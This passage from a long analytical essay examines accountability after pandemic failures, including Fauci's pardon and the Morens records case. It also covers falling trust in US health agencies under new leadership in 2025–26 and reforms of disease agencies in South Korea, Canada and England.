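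Almost any prosecution over the timing of a lockdown would face the same difficulty. Even if Knock and colleagues' central estimate for England is right, a person who died in the first wave would have had, on average, only about a 47 per cent chance of surviving it if the government had introduced measures a week earlier. The estimate justifies severe criticism of the decision, but it cannot prove beyond reasonable doubt that the delay killed any particular person. Criminal law requires an identifiable victim or a breach of a specific rule, and bad policy often involves neither.

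### Fauci's pardon and refusal to testify

On 20 January 2025, in his last hours as president, Joe Biden announced a pardon for Fauci, whom prosecutors had not charged with a crime. It covers federal offences connected with Fauci's government work from 1 January 2014 to 19 January 2025. Biden said it should not be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. The pardon protected Fauci from a vindictive prosecution over his work in that period, but it also made a court much less likely to examine the accusations and confirm or reject them.

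Paul's Senate committee called Fauci to testify on 29 July 2026. He refused to answer more than 100 times, citing his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress* (Greene, 2026) reports that Fauci said Paul wanted him to say anything that would help put him "behind bars". Paul replied that a pardoned man has nothing to fear from the truth. Senator Josh Hawley cited an 1896 Supreme Court decision to support the same view, according to *Fauci's Biden autopen pardon won't spare him from prosecution* (CLG News, 2026), a repost of a *New York Post* report.

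Their argument has gaps. A presidential pardon does not prevent a state from bringing charges. President Trump also maintains that Biden's pardons are void, and if he is right, Fauci could face federal charges for his past conduct. Even Bill Shipley, a former prosecutor who supports Trump, thought this gave Fauci grounds to stay silent, according to Raw Story's *Trump's voided presidential pardon backfires in Fauci fight* (2026). Fear of a perjury charge over the new testimony is a weaker reason, because courts generally expect a witness to avoid perjury by telling the truth.

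On 6 August the committee voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour. The Justice Department had not decided whether to prosecute him by 21 September, when Brandenburg (2026) argued in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* that a prosecution would be a sham and would weaken the government's ability to protect public health.

The hearing produced almost no new information about the pandemic. Supporters of no-blame investigation predict this result when the questioner also wants to punish the witness. Congress can compel testimony by promising not to use it against the witness, but two-thirds of the committee must agree, so a committee divided 8 to 7 would need votes from both parties. False answers would still be a crime, so the promise would not have removed all of Fauci's stated fear.

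### The Morens case

From 2006 to 2022, David Morens advised Fauci at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the NIH that Fauci led. House Republicans investigating the pandemic's origins obtained emails in which Morens discussed avoiding public-records requests. In one he wrote that he had learned "how to make emails disappear". He told Congress that he had not tried to evade the law, and apologised for how he handled records.

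In April 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against David Morens, a former senior NIAID official who had advised Anthony Fauci. The charges were conspiracy, falsifying or destroying records in federal investigations, and concealing records, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that he had used private email to hide discussions about research grants, including an effort to revive a controversial grant for coronavirus research. Morens at first pleaded not guilty. ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) reports that on 18 August he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries up to five years in prison, and that the judge set sentencing for 12 November. Prosecutors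 did not charge Fauci in the case.

The plea establishes that Morens took part in a conspiracy to conceal records, but it does not establish the other charges. None of the charges concerned mistaken advice about masks, lockdowns or vaccines. The plea also does not show where the virus came from. Paul and other Republicans say it came from a Chinese laboratory and that Fauci and Morens covered this up, which both men deny. NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026) notes that many researchers think the available evidence favours a natural origin.

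NPR also quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, who called the criminal prosecution of scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic", though she would not discuss either man's case. Her warning applies much more to prosecutions over advice that proved wrong or unpopular than to the case of an official who has admitted conspiring to hide public records. Robert Fisher, a lawyer not involved in the case, thought the charges looked solid. But if an administration investigates only its opponents for concealment, even a sound conviction may persuade half the public that the law is being used for revenge.

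## A change of leadership observed: US health agencies, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025 President Trump put three critics of the public-health establishment in charge of it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for about twenty years, became health secretary. Jay Bhattacharya, a co-author of the Great Barrington Declaration, took over the NIH. Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University who had opposed vaccine mandates, took over the FDA. These appointments are the clearest case so far of a government choosing critics to repair the institutions they had criticized. Several pollsters were already tracking trust in the agencies when the change began.

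### The case for putting critics in charge

Kennedy wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2025 that "bureaucratic inertia, politicized science and mission creep" had squandered the public's trust in the CDC. That week he told senators that the people at the agency who had put masks on children and closed schools would be leaving. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, Bhattacharya accused the NIH's former leaders of overseeing "a culture of cover-up" and of not tolerating ideas that differed from their own.

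In the *New England Journal of Medicine* that May, Makary and his vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, argued that distrust had spread from COVID-19 boosters to vaccination in general and was now reducing uptake of the measles vaccine, which they called safe and highly effective. They proposed to ask for new trials before approving further boosters for healthy people under 65.

Bhattacharya took the argument furthest in August 2025, after the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. He wrote in *The Washington Post* that the technology had failed to earn the public's trust. By that reasoning, public distrust is a reason to abandon a product whether or not the distrust is deserved. O'Neill warned against confusing trust with trustworthiness in this way.

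Kennedy's diagnosis was partly right. Gallup's rating of the CDC had not recovered in three years under the agency's own leaders, and few Republicans thought it was doing a good job. Francis Collins, the former NIH director who had dismissed the declaration's authors as fringe, later said "We totally blew it" and admitted that he had paid too little attention to the harm lockdowns did, according to KFF Health News' *The Covid ‘Contrarians’ Are in Power*. But Kennedy overstated how much trust had fallen. In March 2025, 77 per cent of Americans, including most Republicans, still trusted the CDC's health recommendations. He also blamed the agency for school closures that governors and local officials had ordered.

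The argument also has a gap, because even if the people who lost the public's trust could not win it back, their critics might not be able to either. Officials who appeal to people who distrusted the old leadership may repel those who trusted it. A change of leaders raises overall trust only if more people gain trust than lose it.

### Who ran the agencies

The Senate confirmed Kennedy in February 2025 and Bhattacharya and Makary in March. Within days of the March votes, the health department announced that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, roughly 2,400 of them at the CDC.

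On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on who should get which vaccines. He called for a "clean sweep" and said the members had too many conflicts of interest. He also complained that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. Members serve staggered terms, which exist partly to stop one administration from choosing a whole committee. Two days later he named eight replacements, including Martin Kulldorff, another author of the Great Barrington Declaration, who became chair.

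Finding someone to run the CDC was harder. Trump first nominated David Weldon, a doctor and former congressman, but withdrew the nomination in March 2025 for lack of votes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). The Senate confirmed his second choice, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, in July. The administration removed her in late August, 29 days into the job, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026).

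Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she promise in advance to approve the new vaccine committee's recommendations and that she dismiss career officials without cause. Kennedy denied asking for the promise. He said he had asked her whether she was trustworthy and she had answered no. Her lawyers called his account false. Debra Houry, the agency's deputy director and chief medical officer, resigned over Monarez's dismissal, and several other senior scientists resigned with her.

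Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, then ran the CDC as acting director until he left the department in February 2026. Bhattacharya replaced him while continuing to lead the NIH, so for almost six months one of the best-known critics of the pandemic response headed both agencies. On 5 August 2026, after eighteen months of turnover at the CDC, the Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz as director by 51 votes to 44. *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum* (Huang, 2026) reports that the agency she took over had lost thousands of employees. Schwartz had been deputy surgeon general in Trump's first term and was serving under Jerome Adams in 2020 when he told Americans that masks did not work.

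Makary, the critic who had become head of the FDA, left in May 2026 after a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes, which he did not want to authorise. Prasad had left a few weeks earlier. Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026) reports that Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House adviser, to succeed Makary in August.

Schwartz soon faced a test of her independence. On 26 August Kennedy said in Florida that "we are actually restoring faith in the public health agencies" and that people should get the measles vaccine. About a week later, Reuters reported that he had asked Schwartz to remove two deaths in Pennsylvania from the CDC's online measles count because he doubted that measles had contributed to them. The agency left them out of its next update, with a note that the available information did not establish the cause. The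 note may be accurate, but readers cannot tell whether the CDC's scientists reached that view themselves or adopted it because the secretary asked.

### The vaccine schedule in court

Kennedy's new committee began to change the childhood vaccine schedule in September 2025. It recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on the hepatitis B vaccine, according to *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025). In December the CDC, which had recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, limited that recommendation to babies whose mothers had the virus or whose mothers' infection status was unknown. It told other parents to decide with their doctor.

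The CDC made a much larger change on 5 January 2026. It had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, and it reduced that number to 11. Officials modeled the new schedule on Denmark's. Techdirt, a website hostile to Kennedy, objected that he had bypassed the usual process, including his own reconstituted committee. It also cited a Danish official's point that Denmark has free universal healthcare and a public that largely trusts its institutions. Vaccinating against fewer diseases is safer in a country that can rely on nearly every sick child seeing a doctor early.

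The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January schedule, which had been in force for ten weeks. He also set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of its members from serving. The law requires advisory committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored this and picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

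The administration appealed only against the ban on the 13 members, not the ruling on the schedule and the votes. At a hearing in Boston on 6 October, the appeal judges seemed doubtful about the ban. The court's chief judge, David Barron, said it was hard to know "precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". Kennedy may therefore win back the power to choose his advisers even though his changes to the schedule remain blocked.

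Trump responded to the ruling with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. A federal judge in California has allowed a coalition of states to pursue a separate challenge to the cuts. The states say the changes could raise the cost of their health programmes and force them to rewrite their laws, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

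The committee has not met since the ruling. The government's lawyers say it has too few members for a valid vote and that a court might block any new appointments. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA had just approved a new flu vaccine that had done well in tests on older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines was at a standstill. In June the department adopted a new charter that narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines and gives more weight to other ways of preventing disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear the charter will make vaccines harder to get. The department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

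Murphy's ruling illustrates how much power an independent outsider has. He could stop a change that officials had made improperly, but he could not supply a working committee. The experts whom Kennedy had dismissed in June 2025 did not get their seats back.

### Trust after a year of new leadership

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation repeated their poll between 19 March and 1 April 2026, starting three days after Murphy's ruling. Trust in the CDC's recommendations had fallen from 77 to 50 per cent in a year, after hardly changing for three years. Gallup's rating of the agency's work fell from 40 per cent in 2024 to 31 in 2025 and 26 in September 2026, the lowest it has recorded. In the latest poll, 44 per cent called the CDC's work poor, a record high.

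| Survey | Group | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation: trust the CDC's recommendations | All adults | 77% (March 2025) | 50% (March–April 2026) |
| | Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| | Independents | 77% | 47% |
| | Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| Adkins, reporting Gallup: CDC's work excellent or good | All adults | 40% (2024) | 26% (September 2026) |
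| | Democrats and leaners | 65% | 20% |
| | Republicans and leaners | 19% | 32% |

Both surveys show a partisan reversal in trust in the CDC. In Gallup's series, Democrats rated the agency 46 points higher than Republicans did in 2024 and 12 points lower in 2026. Most of the change came from Democrats, whose ratings fell by 45 points while Republicans' rose by 13. On Harvard's question, trust among Republicans rose by only 4 points, which could be chance in a subgroup of one poll.

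The Republican figures are the most direct test of the critics' promise, because it was Republicans whose trust had collapsed. In Gallup's series, their rating of the CDC fell by 54 points to a low in 2021 and has since risen by 16. The CDC has therefore recovered less than a third of what it lost among them, under a Republican president and with critics of the pandemic response in charge.

Two other surveys also found that trust fell, but by different amounts. KFF (2026) found in early 2026 that trust in the CDC was at its lowest since the pandemic and that fewer than half of Americans had confidence in federal agencies to make recommendations on childhood vaccines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which asks whether the agencies give the public trustworthy information, found a smaller decline, with confidence in the CDC falling from 76 per cent in February 2024 to 67 per cent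 a year later and 60 per cent in February 2026.

Question order may explain part of the difference between Annenberg's 60 per cent and Harvard's 50. Harvard's pollsters asked about the CDC straight after two questions that mentioned the periods before and during the Trump administration. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Annenberg's director, told PBS that this made partisan answers more likely (Grabenstein, 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*). Her criticism is reasonable, and the 58-point fall among Democrats may be somewhat overstated. But Gallup's telephone poll shows a similar fall among Democrats.

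The decline was greatest among the CDC's firmest supporters, who were also the most likely to act on its advice. The share of Harvard's respondents who trusted its recommendations a great deal fell from 38 to 12 per cent, while the share who trusted them somewhat barely changed. Similarly, the share of Annenberg's respondents who were very confident in the CDC fell from 29 to 13 per cent between September 2024 and August 2026.

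Makary disputed this reading of the polls. When NBC News asked him in December 2025 about falling trust in the FDA, he cited the steep fall in trust that Perlis and colleagues had found. Their data cover trust in doctors and hospitals only up to January 2024, so they cannot explain why trust in a federal agency fell in 2025. Annenberg's researchers pointed out that trust in people's own doctors had been flat since 2023, both in Annenberg's data and in the data set Perlis had used. Laura Gibson, one of the researchers, told Medical Economics that they saw no evidence that the administration was restoring trust in the agencies.

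### A rough estimate of the federal effect

Americans might have lost trust in health agencies in 2025 and 2026 no matter who ran them, because of measles outbreaks or false claims on social media, for example. We can partly account for this by comparing the CDC with health agencies that Kennedy did not control. In the Harvard poll, trust in the recommendations of state agencies fell from 80 to 66 per cent, and trust in those of local agencies fell from 82 to 70 per cent.

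The CDC therefore lost 27 points, state agencies 14 and local agencies 12. If the CDC would have lost only as much as state or local agencies did under ordinary leadership, the federal changes account for 13 points (27 minus 14) or 15 points (27 minus 12). This method, which economists call difference in differences, attributes about half of the CDC's loss to something particular to the federal government.

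The estimate is probably wrong, but it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low. State and local departments depend on CDC money and advice, and in March 2025 the federal health department tried to take back about $11 billion in grants to them. Some people may also think of "public health" as one thing and have lost faith in all of it when the CDC changed. If events in Washington caused 5 of the 14 points that state agencies lost, the background decline would be only 9 points and the federal effect would be 18.

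The estimate could just as easily be too high, because the CDC answers to the president, while a state health department answers to a governor who may belong to the other party. If the return of any Republican president would have lowered trust in the CDC by 6 points among Democrats and independents, the new leaders' conduct would account for only 7 to 9 of the 13 to 15 points. Sampling error could also move the estimate by three or four points either way.

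Comparing the federal agencies with people's own clinicians gives a slightly lower estimate. Federal politics should have much less effect on confidence in one's own doctor or nurse, which went from 88 to 87 per cent in Annenberg's surveys between September 2024 and August 2026. Over the same period, confidence in the CDC fell from 72 to 61 per cent, in the FDA from 72 to 59 and in the NIH from 74 to 60. Subtracting the one-point fall for clinicians leaves falls of 10, 12 and 13 points. Clinicians are a less similar comparison than state agencies, but they are also less exposed to spillover from the CDC. Both comparisons suggest that the federal changes reduced trust in the CDC by roughly 10 to 15 points.

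### Policies, turmoil or the president's party

These comparisons can't show which federal change reduced trust. The simplest explanation is that Democrats stopped trusting the CDC because Trump was in charge of it.

Gallup's older figures count against this. In 2019, also under Trump, about 59 per cent of non-Republicans thought well of the CDC's work, judging by the national and Republican ratings. In 2026, with Trump in office again, 20 per cent of Democrats did. The pandemic may have made Democrats more sensitive to who runs the CDC. But in March 2025, two months after Trump returned and several weeks after Kennedy took office, 92 per cent of them still trusted the agency's advice, and most of those stopped trusting it later.

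The president's party still seems to have mattered somewhat. Annenberg's figures for all three agencies were steady through 2024 but had fallen to 67 per cent by February 2025. For the CDC, this drop accounted for 5 of the 11 points it had lost by August 2026. Kennedy had barely started work in February 2025, so people were reacting to the election result or to what they expected of him.

The new policies are harder to separate from the turmoil of layoffs, dismissals and vacancies. In the Harvard poll, 68 per cent of Americans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, 66 per cent that leaders were focused on the wrong priorities and 61 per cent that they had cut programmes too far. Overall, 55 per cent disapproved of the agencies' actions, so some people who did not disapprove shared the worry about personal beliefs. Gillian SteelFisher,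 who directs Harvard's opinion research programme, told Grabenstein that people felt officials were making decisions "without following standard practices".

The timing of the declines offers some evidence about their causes. In Annenberg's surveys, trust in the NIH fell to its present level in August 2025. The NIH does not set vaccine policy, though it had cancelled many research grants that year. Trust in the CDC and FDA fell in December, more than three months after Monarez's removal. By then the CDC had rewritten its web page on autism and was dropping the hepatitis B vaccine for most newborns, so the timing fits the vaccine policies better than her dismissal. But the survey takes place only every few months, and trust in the FDA fell at the same time as trust in the CDC, even though the FDA had no part in the hepatitis B decision.

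People supported some of the new leaders' proposals and opposed others. In the Harvard poll, 60 per cent supported the administration's changes to federal dietary guidelines, and about 90 per cent liked the advice to avoid or sharply limit sugar and highly processed food, but 58 per cent opposed a smaller childhood vaccine schedule. Agencies other than the CDC issue the dietary advice, so its popularity may have done little for trust in the CDC.

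Americans also trust an agency's scientists more than its leaders. In Annenberg's February 2026 survey, 67 per cent had confidence in career scientists at the CDC, FDA and NIH to give trustworthy information, but only 43 per cent had confidence in the agencies' leaders. A single survey cannot show when that gap opened. Confidence in Kennedy was 38 per cent, unchanged since he took office. Asked to recall Fauci's time in office, 54 per cent said they had been confident in him, although nostalgia and dislike of his successors may have raised that figure.

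The new leaders' actions seem to be the main cause of the fall in trust, and partisanship seems to explain why it was so lopsided. If Democrats had been reacting only to the president, they would have lost trust in the CDC sooner.

### Whether this was a fair test of critics

Supporters of the new leaders can answer that polls are the wrong measure. If Democrats had trusted the CDC too much, a fall in their trust would be an improvement. Reform may also be unpopular before it works.

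That defence requires the agencies to have become more trustworthy, and the best evidence suggests they have become less so. The critics complained that officials in 2020 acted without proper evidence or debate and shut out people who disagreed. Kennedy's department then changed the vaccine schedule for millions of children without a vote by its advisers, and a judge found that it had chosen those advisers unlawfully. The administration did not appeal against the part of the ruling that blocked the change.

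More time may help them, since eighteen months is short for rebuilding an institution, but there is little sign of improvement so far. Gallup's rating fell in both the first and second years. Annenberg's readings fell in 2025, according to Rozansky, and have been roughly level since. Annenberg's latest survey began on 4 August 2026, the day before Schwartz's confirmation, so it is not evidence about her leadership.

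A better objection is that Kennedy is an unusual critic. He had opposed vaccines since long before 2020, and his largest changes concerned childhood vaccines, which had little to do with the failed test kit, the first mask advice or school closures. Bhattacharya and Makary were more typical critics of the pandemic response, but they worked for him. In the earlier worked example, replacement makes things worse when the politician making the appointments selects for something other than ability, and Trump may have done that. A government that had chosen critics for the quality of their predictions might have had better results.

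The change of leaders also did not begin with an investigation, which is the first part of any cleanup. Congress and the Biden administration had dropped plans for a national commission on the pandemic. Instead, Philip Zelikow, who ran the commission on the attacks of 11 September, led a privately funded group that published its findings as a book. In 2023 Bhattacharya, Makary and others called for a larger study. KFF Health News reports that the following year Bhattacharya held a conference at Stanford on the lessons of the pandemic and invited public-health leaders who had thought his ideas reckless, but none of them came. When the critics took office, the two sides had still not agreed on what had gone wrong.

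The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence about the effects of giving critics control of an agency with no agreed account of its failures and few checks on whom they appoint. They are weaker evidence about the effects of having critics take part in an inquiry or share power with people who disagree with them.

### Where people went for advice instead

Many Americans who stopped relying on the CDC looked for other experts. Annenberg found that 77 per cent had confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics and 73 per cent in the American Medical Association, compared with 60 per cent for the CDC. The academy kept recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all newborns after the CDC stopped. When Annenberg asked whose advice people would accept if the two disagreed on this, 42 per cent chose the academy and 11 per cent the CDC.

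Another 32 per cent of adults were unsure and 16 per cent would accept neither recommendation, so almost half had no source they would follow when the experts disagreed. Jamieson told Grabenstein that until recently people didn't have to choose, because the government and the doctors' organisations gave the same advice.

States also organised their own health advice. In September 2025 California, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance, which Hawaii soon joined, and a group of north-eastern states set up a similar body. In October fifteen Democratic governors created a national alliance to share health data and guidance. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, reviews the evidence on vaccines and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions.

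The western states largely endorse what the medical societies recommend, so they are not fully independent sources, and by Goldman's reasoning their agreement gives a layperson little extra evidence. Almost all members of the state alliances also have Democratic governors, so a Republican may regard the alliances' advice the way a Democrat now regards the CDC's.

Many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and some are writing their own guidance (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). In a March 2026 survey of 1,002 physicians reported by Medical Economics, 28 per cent said that government health agencies often or very often contributed to the misinformation patients brought to them, and 85 per cent said the same of social media.

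The substitutes can issue advice as the CDC does, but they lack its legal powers. The vaccine committee's recommendations affect what insurers pay for once the CDC adopts them. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal government buys through Vaccines for Children, a programme that serves roughly half of American children. Rochelle Walensky, the former CDC director, told a conference of infectious-disease specialists in autumn 2026 that no new policies on this coverage were moving forward while the committee could not meet. Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, said at the same conference that the medical societies lacked the resources to replace the committee and called their work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026). Private insurers promised in September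 2025 to keep covering every vaccine that the CDC recommended at the start of that month, but only through the end of 2026.

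## Case comparisons: agencies reformed, abolished or newly created

Other governments have tried to repair failed agencies differently from the United States. South Korea strengthened its existing disease agency, Canada and Australia created new ones, England abolished one during the pandemic, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. The cases can be compared by who made the changes, whether people or structure changed, what new powers the agency got, and how it performed when next tested.

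### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a man returned to South Korea from the Gulf with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of patients known to have it. He visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then part of the health ministry, at first declined to test him because he had reported visiting Bahrain, which had no known cases. Its staff then traced only people who had been within two metres of him for at least an hour, and missed others who had caught the disease elsewhere on the ward. In all, 186 people fell ill and 38 died.

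President Park Geun-hye replaced her health minister that August. Critics had attacked his decision to withhold the names of hospitals with MERS patients, according to KFF's *South Korea replaces health minister criticized over MERS outbreak*, a summary of a Reuters report. A hospital doctor from outside the agency became its director in early 2016. That year the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, decided to discipline nine health officials, the Seoul newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported.

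One of them was Jeong Eun-kyeong (also spelled Jung Eun-kyung), a doctor who had led contact tracing in the field and briefed the press. The auditors wanted her suspended, which in the Korean civil service amounts to a request to resign, according to Asia Economy's *Jung Eun-kyung, Head of the Central Disease Control Headquarters for COVID-19*. The head of the personnel ministry, who knew her work, pushed for a lighter penalty, and she lost part of one month's pay instead. South Korea punished her but kept her, as New Zealand did with its health minister in 2020.

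A new president, Moon Jae-in, made Jeong director of the agency in July 2017, as Asia Economy's *White Hair, Frugal Business Expenses, and Diligence* records. She led it through the first two years of COVID-19, and when the government separated it from the health ministry in September 2020, she became its first commissioner. She left in May 2022 after another change of president. In 2025 she returned as health minister under President Lee Jae-myung, according to KoreaWho's November profile, *Jeong Eun-kyeong*.

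After MERS, the South Korean government raised the agency's director to the rank of vice-minister and hired more epidemiologists. New laws let officials approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency and use phone and bank-card records to trace contacts. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to start work on a test. Officials approved the first commercial kit eight days later. By 11 March South Korea had tested more than 200,000 people, while Britain had tested about 27,000.

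About 900 South Koreans had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, or 18 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in Britain. The reforms don't explain the whole difference. Japan, which had not rebuilt its disease agency after MERS, lost about 28 per million, and Australia, which had no national disease agency, lost about 35. The speed of testing is better evidence for the reforms, because the emergency approvals were a direct response to what had gone wrong in 2015.

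The new powers also let officials publish detailed accounts of where infected people had been, and after an outbreak in Seoul nightclubs in May 2020, some gay men feared that a positive test would reveal their sexuality. The early success did not last. By the time Jeong left, about 24,000 people had died, most of them in the Omicron wave of early 2022.

Her career supports the argument that experience is worth keeping after a failure, but it is only one career. People know about it because it turned out well, and nobody has compiled a list of officials who kept their jobs after one failure and went on to cause another. The penalties may also have driven out other experienced people. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that many experts left public service because they thought the government had blamed disease-control staff too much.

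### Canada after SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), another coronavirus disease, killed 44 people in Canada in 2003, nearly all of them in and around Toronto. The federal health minister asked a committee led by David Naylor, dean of medicine at the University of Toronto, to draw lessons from the outbreak. The committee found that federal and provincial officials had shared information poorly, and it recommended a national agency under a chief public health officer. The government set up the Public Health Agency of Canada the following year, largely from an existing branch of the health department, and Parliament formally established it by law in 2006. The provinces still ran health care and held most of the data, so the agency depended on agreements with them.

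Canada already had an unusual early-warning system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network. Its software and analysts have searched news reports worldwide for signs of outbreaks since 1997. If analysts find something serious, the network can email an alert to about 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad. Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee that the network had issued alerts for SARS and the 2009 influenza pandemic, in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

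Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network issued no alert for COVID-19. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) reports that in 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the network, began requiring senior managers' approval for every alert. The network had been sending between 21 and 61 alerts a year, but it sent one in 2019 and one in 2020, the second about a tick-borne virus in China. Officials told the auditors that analysts had not proposed an alert for COVID-19, and that none was needed because other international sources had already reported the outbreak. The auditors did not find out whether the analysts would have proposed one under the old rules.

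The missing alert probably did Canada itself little harm. On 31 December 2019, Canadian health officials received a daily bulletin with a link to a news article about the pneumonia in Wuhan, and the chief public health officer wrote to her provincial colleagues two days later. Foreign subscribers, however, did not get the bulletin.

The agency made a more serious mistake in judging the risk. Under its own plans, it should have assessed whether a new disease could become a pandemic and how it would affect Canada. Instead, staff used a pilot method designed to describe the danger at one moment. They produced five of these assessments by mid-March and rated the virus's impact as low in the first four. On 12 March provincial health officials asked for aggressive measures, including compulsory quarantine for travellers. The agency raised its rating to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed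 cases. The auditors found little discussion of the low rating in the minutes of the two main response committees.

The agency also had not updated one of its emergency plans since 2013, and it had scheduled the first large test of its joint plan with the provinces for 2020. Hogan said that some data-sharing problems had been "raised repeatedly for more than two decades", according to CTV News' *Public health agency was unprepared, led to lacking early pandemic response*. That is longer than the agency had existed, so it inherited some of the problems that Naylor's committee had wanted it to solve.

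The auditors credited the agency with adapting quickly once the epidemic began, and Canada's death rate from COVID-19 was less than half that of the United States. But provinces made most of the decisions that affected deaths, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how well the agency performed. Its managers accepted the recommendations but maintained that the network had done its job by sending the bulletin. In autumn 2020, while the audit was under way, they wrote down a procedure for issuing alerts.

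Canada did most of what reformers usually ask for. It commissioned outside experts, followed their main recommendation and passed a law. The early-warning system then declined because of an ordinary management decision, a new approval rule that the agency had not told subscribers about. Few people outside the agency could have noticed the change, but a regular outside check on the number of alerts would have revealed the drop within a year.

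### England's abolition of its agency during the pandemic

Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, announced on 18 August 2020 that he would abolish Public Health England (PHE), an agency of his department created in 2013. Its staff had no warning before a Sunday newspaper reported the plan. PHE's infectious-disease work went to what became the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which also absorbed NHS Test and Trace, the testing and contact-tracing service that ministers had set up in May. A new office inside the health department took over work on obesity, smoking and similar problems.

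*Public health by organizational fix?* (Weale, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) examined two competing explanations, using official documents, published research and 13 interviews. The government's explanation was that PHE could not expand testing. PHE's scientists had developed a test in January 2020, but late that month they could run only 400 to 500 a day. On 12 March the government stopped testing people outside hospital, and Hancock's department took over the testing strategy soon afterwards. Widespread community testing did not resume until 18 May. Hancock told MPs that PHE had been "brilliant at the science" but lacked the experience and capacity to work at scale. PHE had also turned away offers of help from university laboratories.

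Some critics thought PHE had the wrong priorities from the start. Snowdon (2021) complained in *Goodbye and good riddance to Public Health England* that PHE had focused on the sugar in biscuits when it should have been preparing for a pandemic.

PHE's defenders replied that ministers were making it a scapegoat. It had not been designed for mass testing, and its budget fell by nearly £100 million between its first and second full years. In 2019 the laboratories of PHE and the health service could together run only about 1,000 diagnostic tests a day, according to a health department submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Weale and colleagues find it hard to believe that a pre-pandemic request from PHE for a reserve on the scale of the £37 billion over two years that the government later allocated to Test and Trace would have succeeded.

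Other bodies had made the same planning mistakes. Britain's experts had mostly expected the next pandemic to be influenza, and in January 2020 SAGE advised against testing people without symptoms.

Weale and colleagues conclude that neither explanation is adequate. They doubt that scapegoating was the main motive, partly because British ministers must answer for their agencies anyway, so abolishing one would not protect them much. That argument is not very strong, since a minister under pressure may try a defence that is unlikely to work. The interviews do not settle the question, because all the interviewees from public health thought Public Health England (PHE) was a scapegoat and had reasons to defend the agency.

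The official explanation accounts much better for ministers' decision to take testing away from PHE in March than for their decision to abolish the whole agency in August, when it no longer ran mass testing. Combining the two bodies made some sense once Test and Trace existed, but ministers could have waited until after the emergency or put Test and Trace under PHE. Test and Trace was not an obvious model, because in its first year it left testing capacity unused, returned results too slowly and was not ready for the expected rise in infections that autumn.

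Hancock had been health secretary since 2018, so an incumbent carried out this repair, but he was reorganising his subordinates rather than his own office. He did not wait for an inquiry. *After the pandemic* (2023), a study of local public-health directors' views by the health think tank CHPI, notes that he did not consult the profession more widely or pass new legislation. The government then paid the consultancy McKinsey more than £500,000 for six weeks' work on the new body's "vision, purpose and narrative". Most of PHE's staff moved to the successor bodies. UKHSA's first chief executive, Jenny Harries, had been one of PHE's regional directors before becoming England's deputy chief medical officer.

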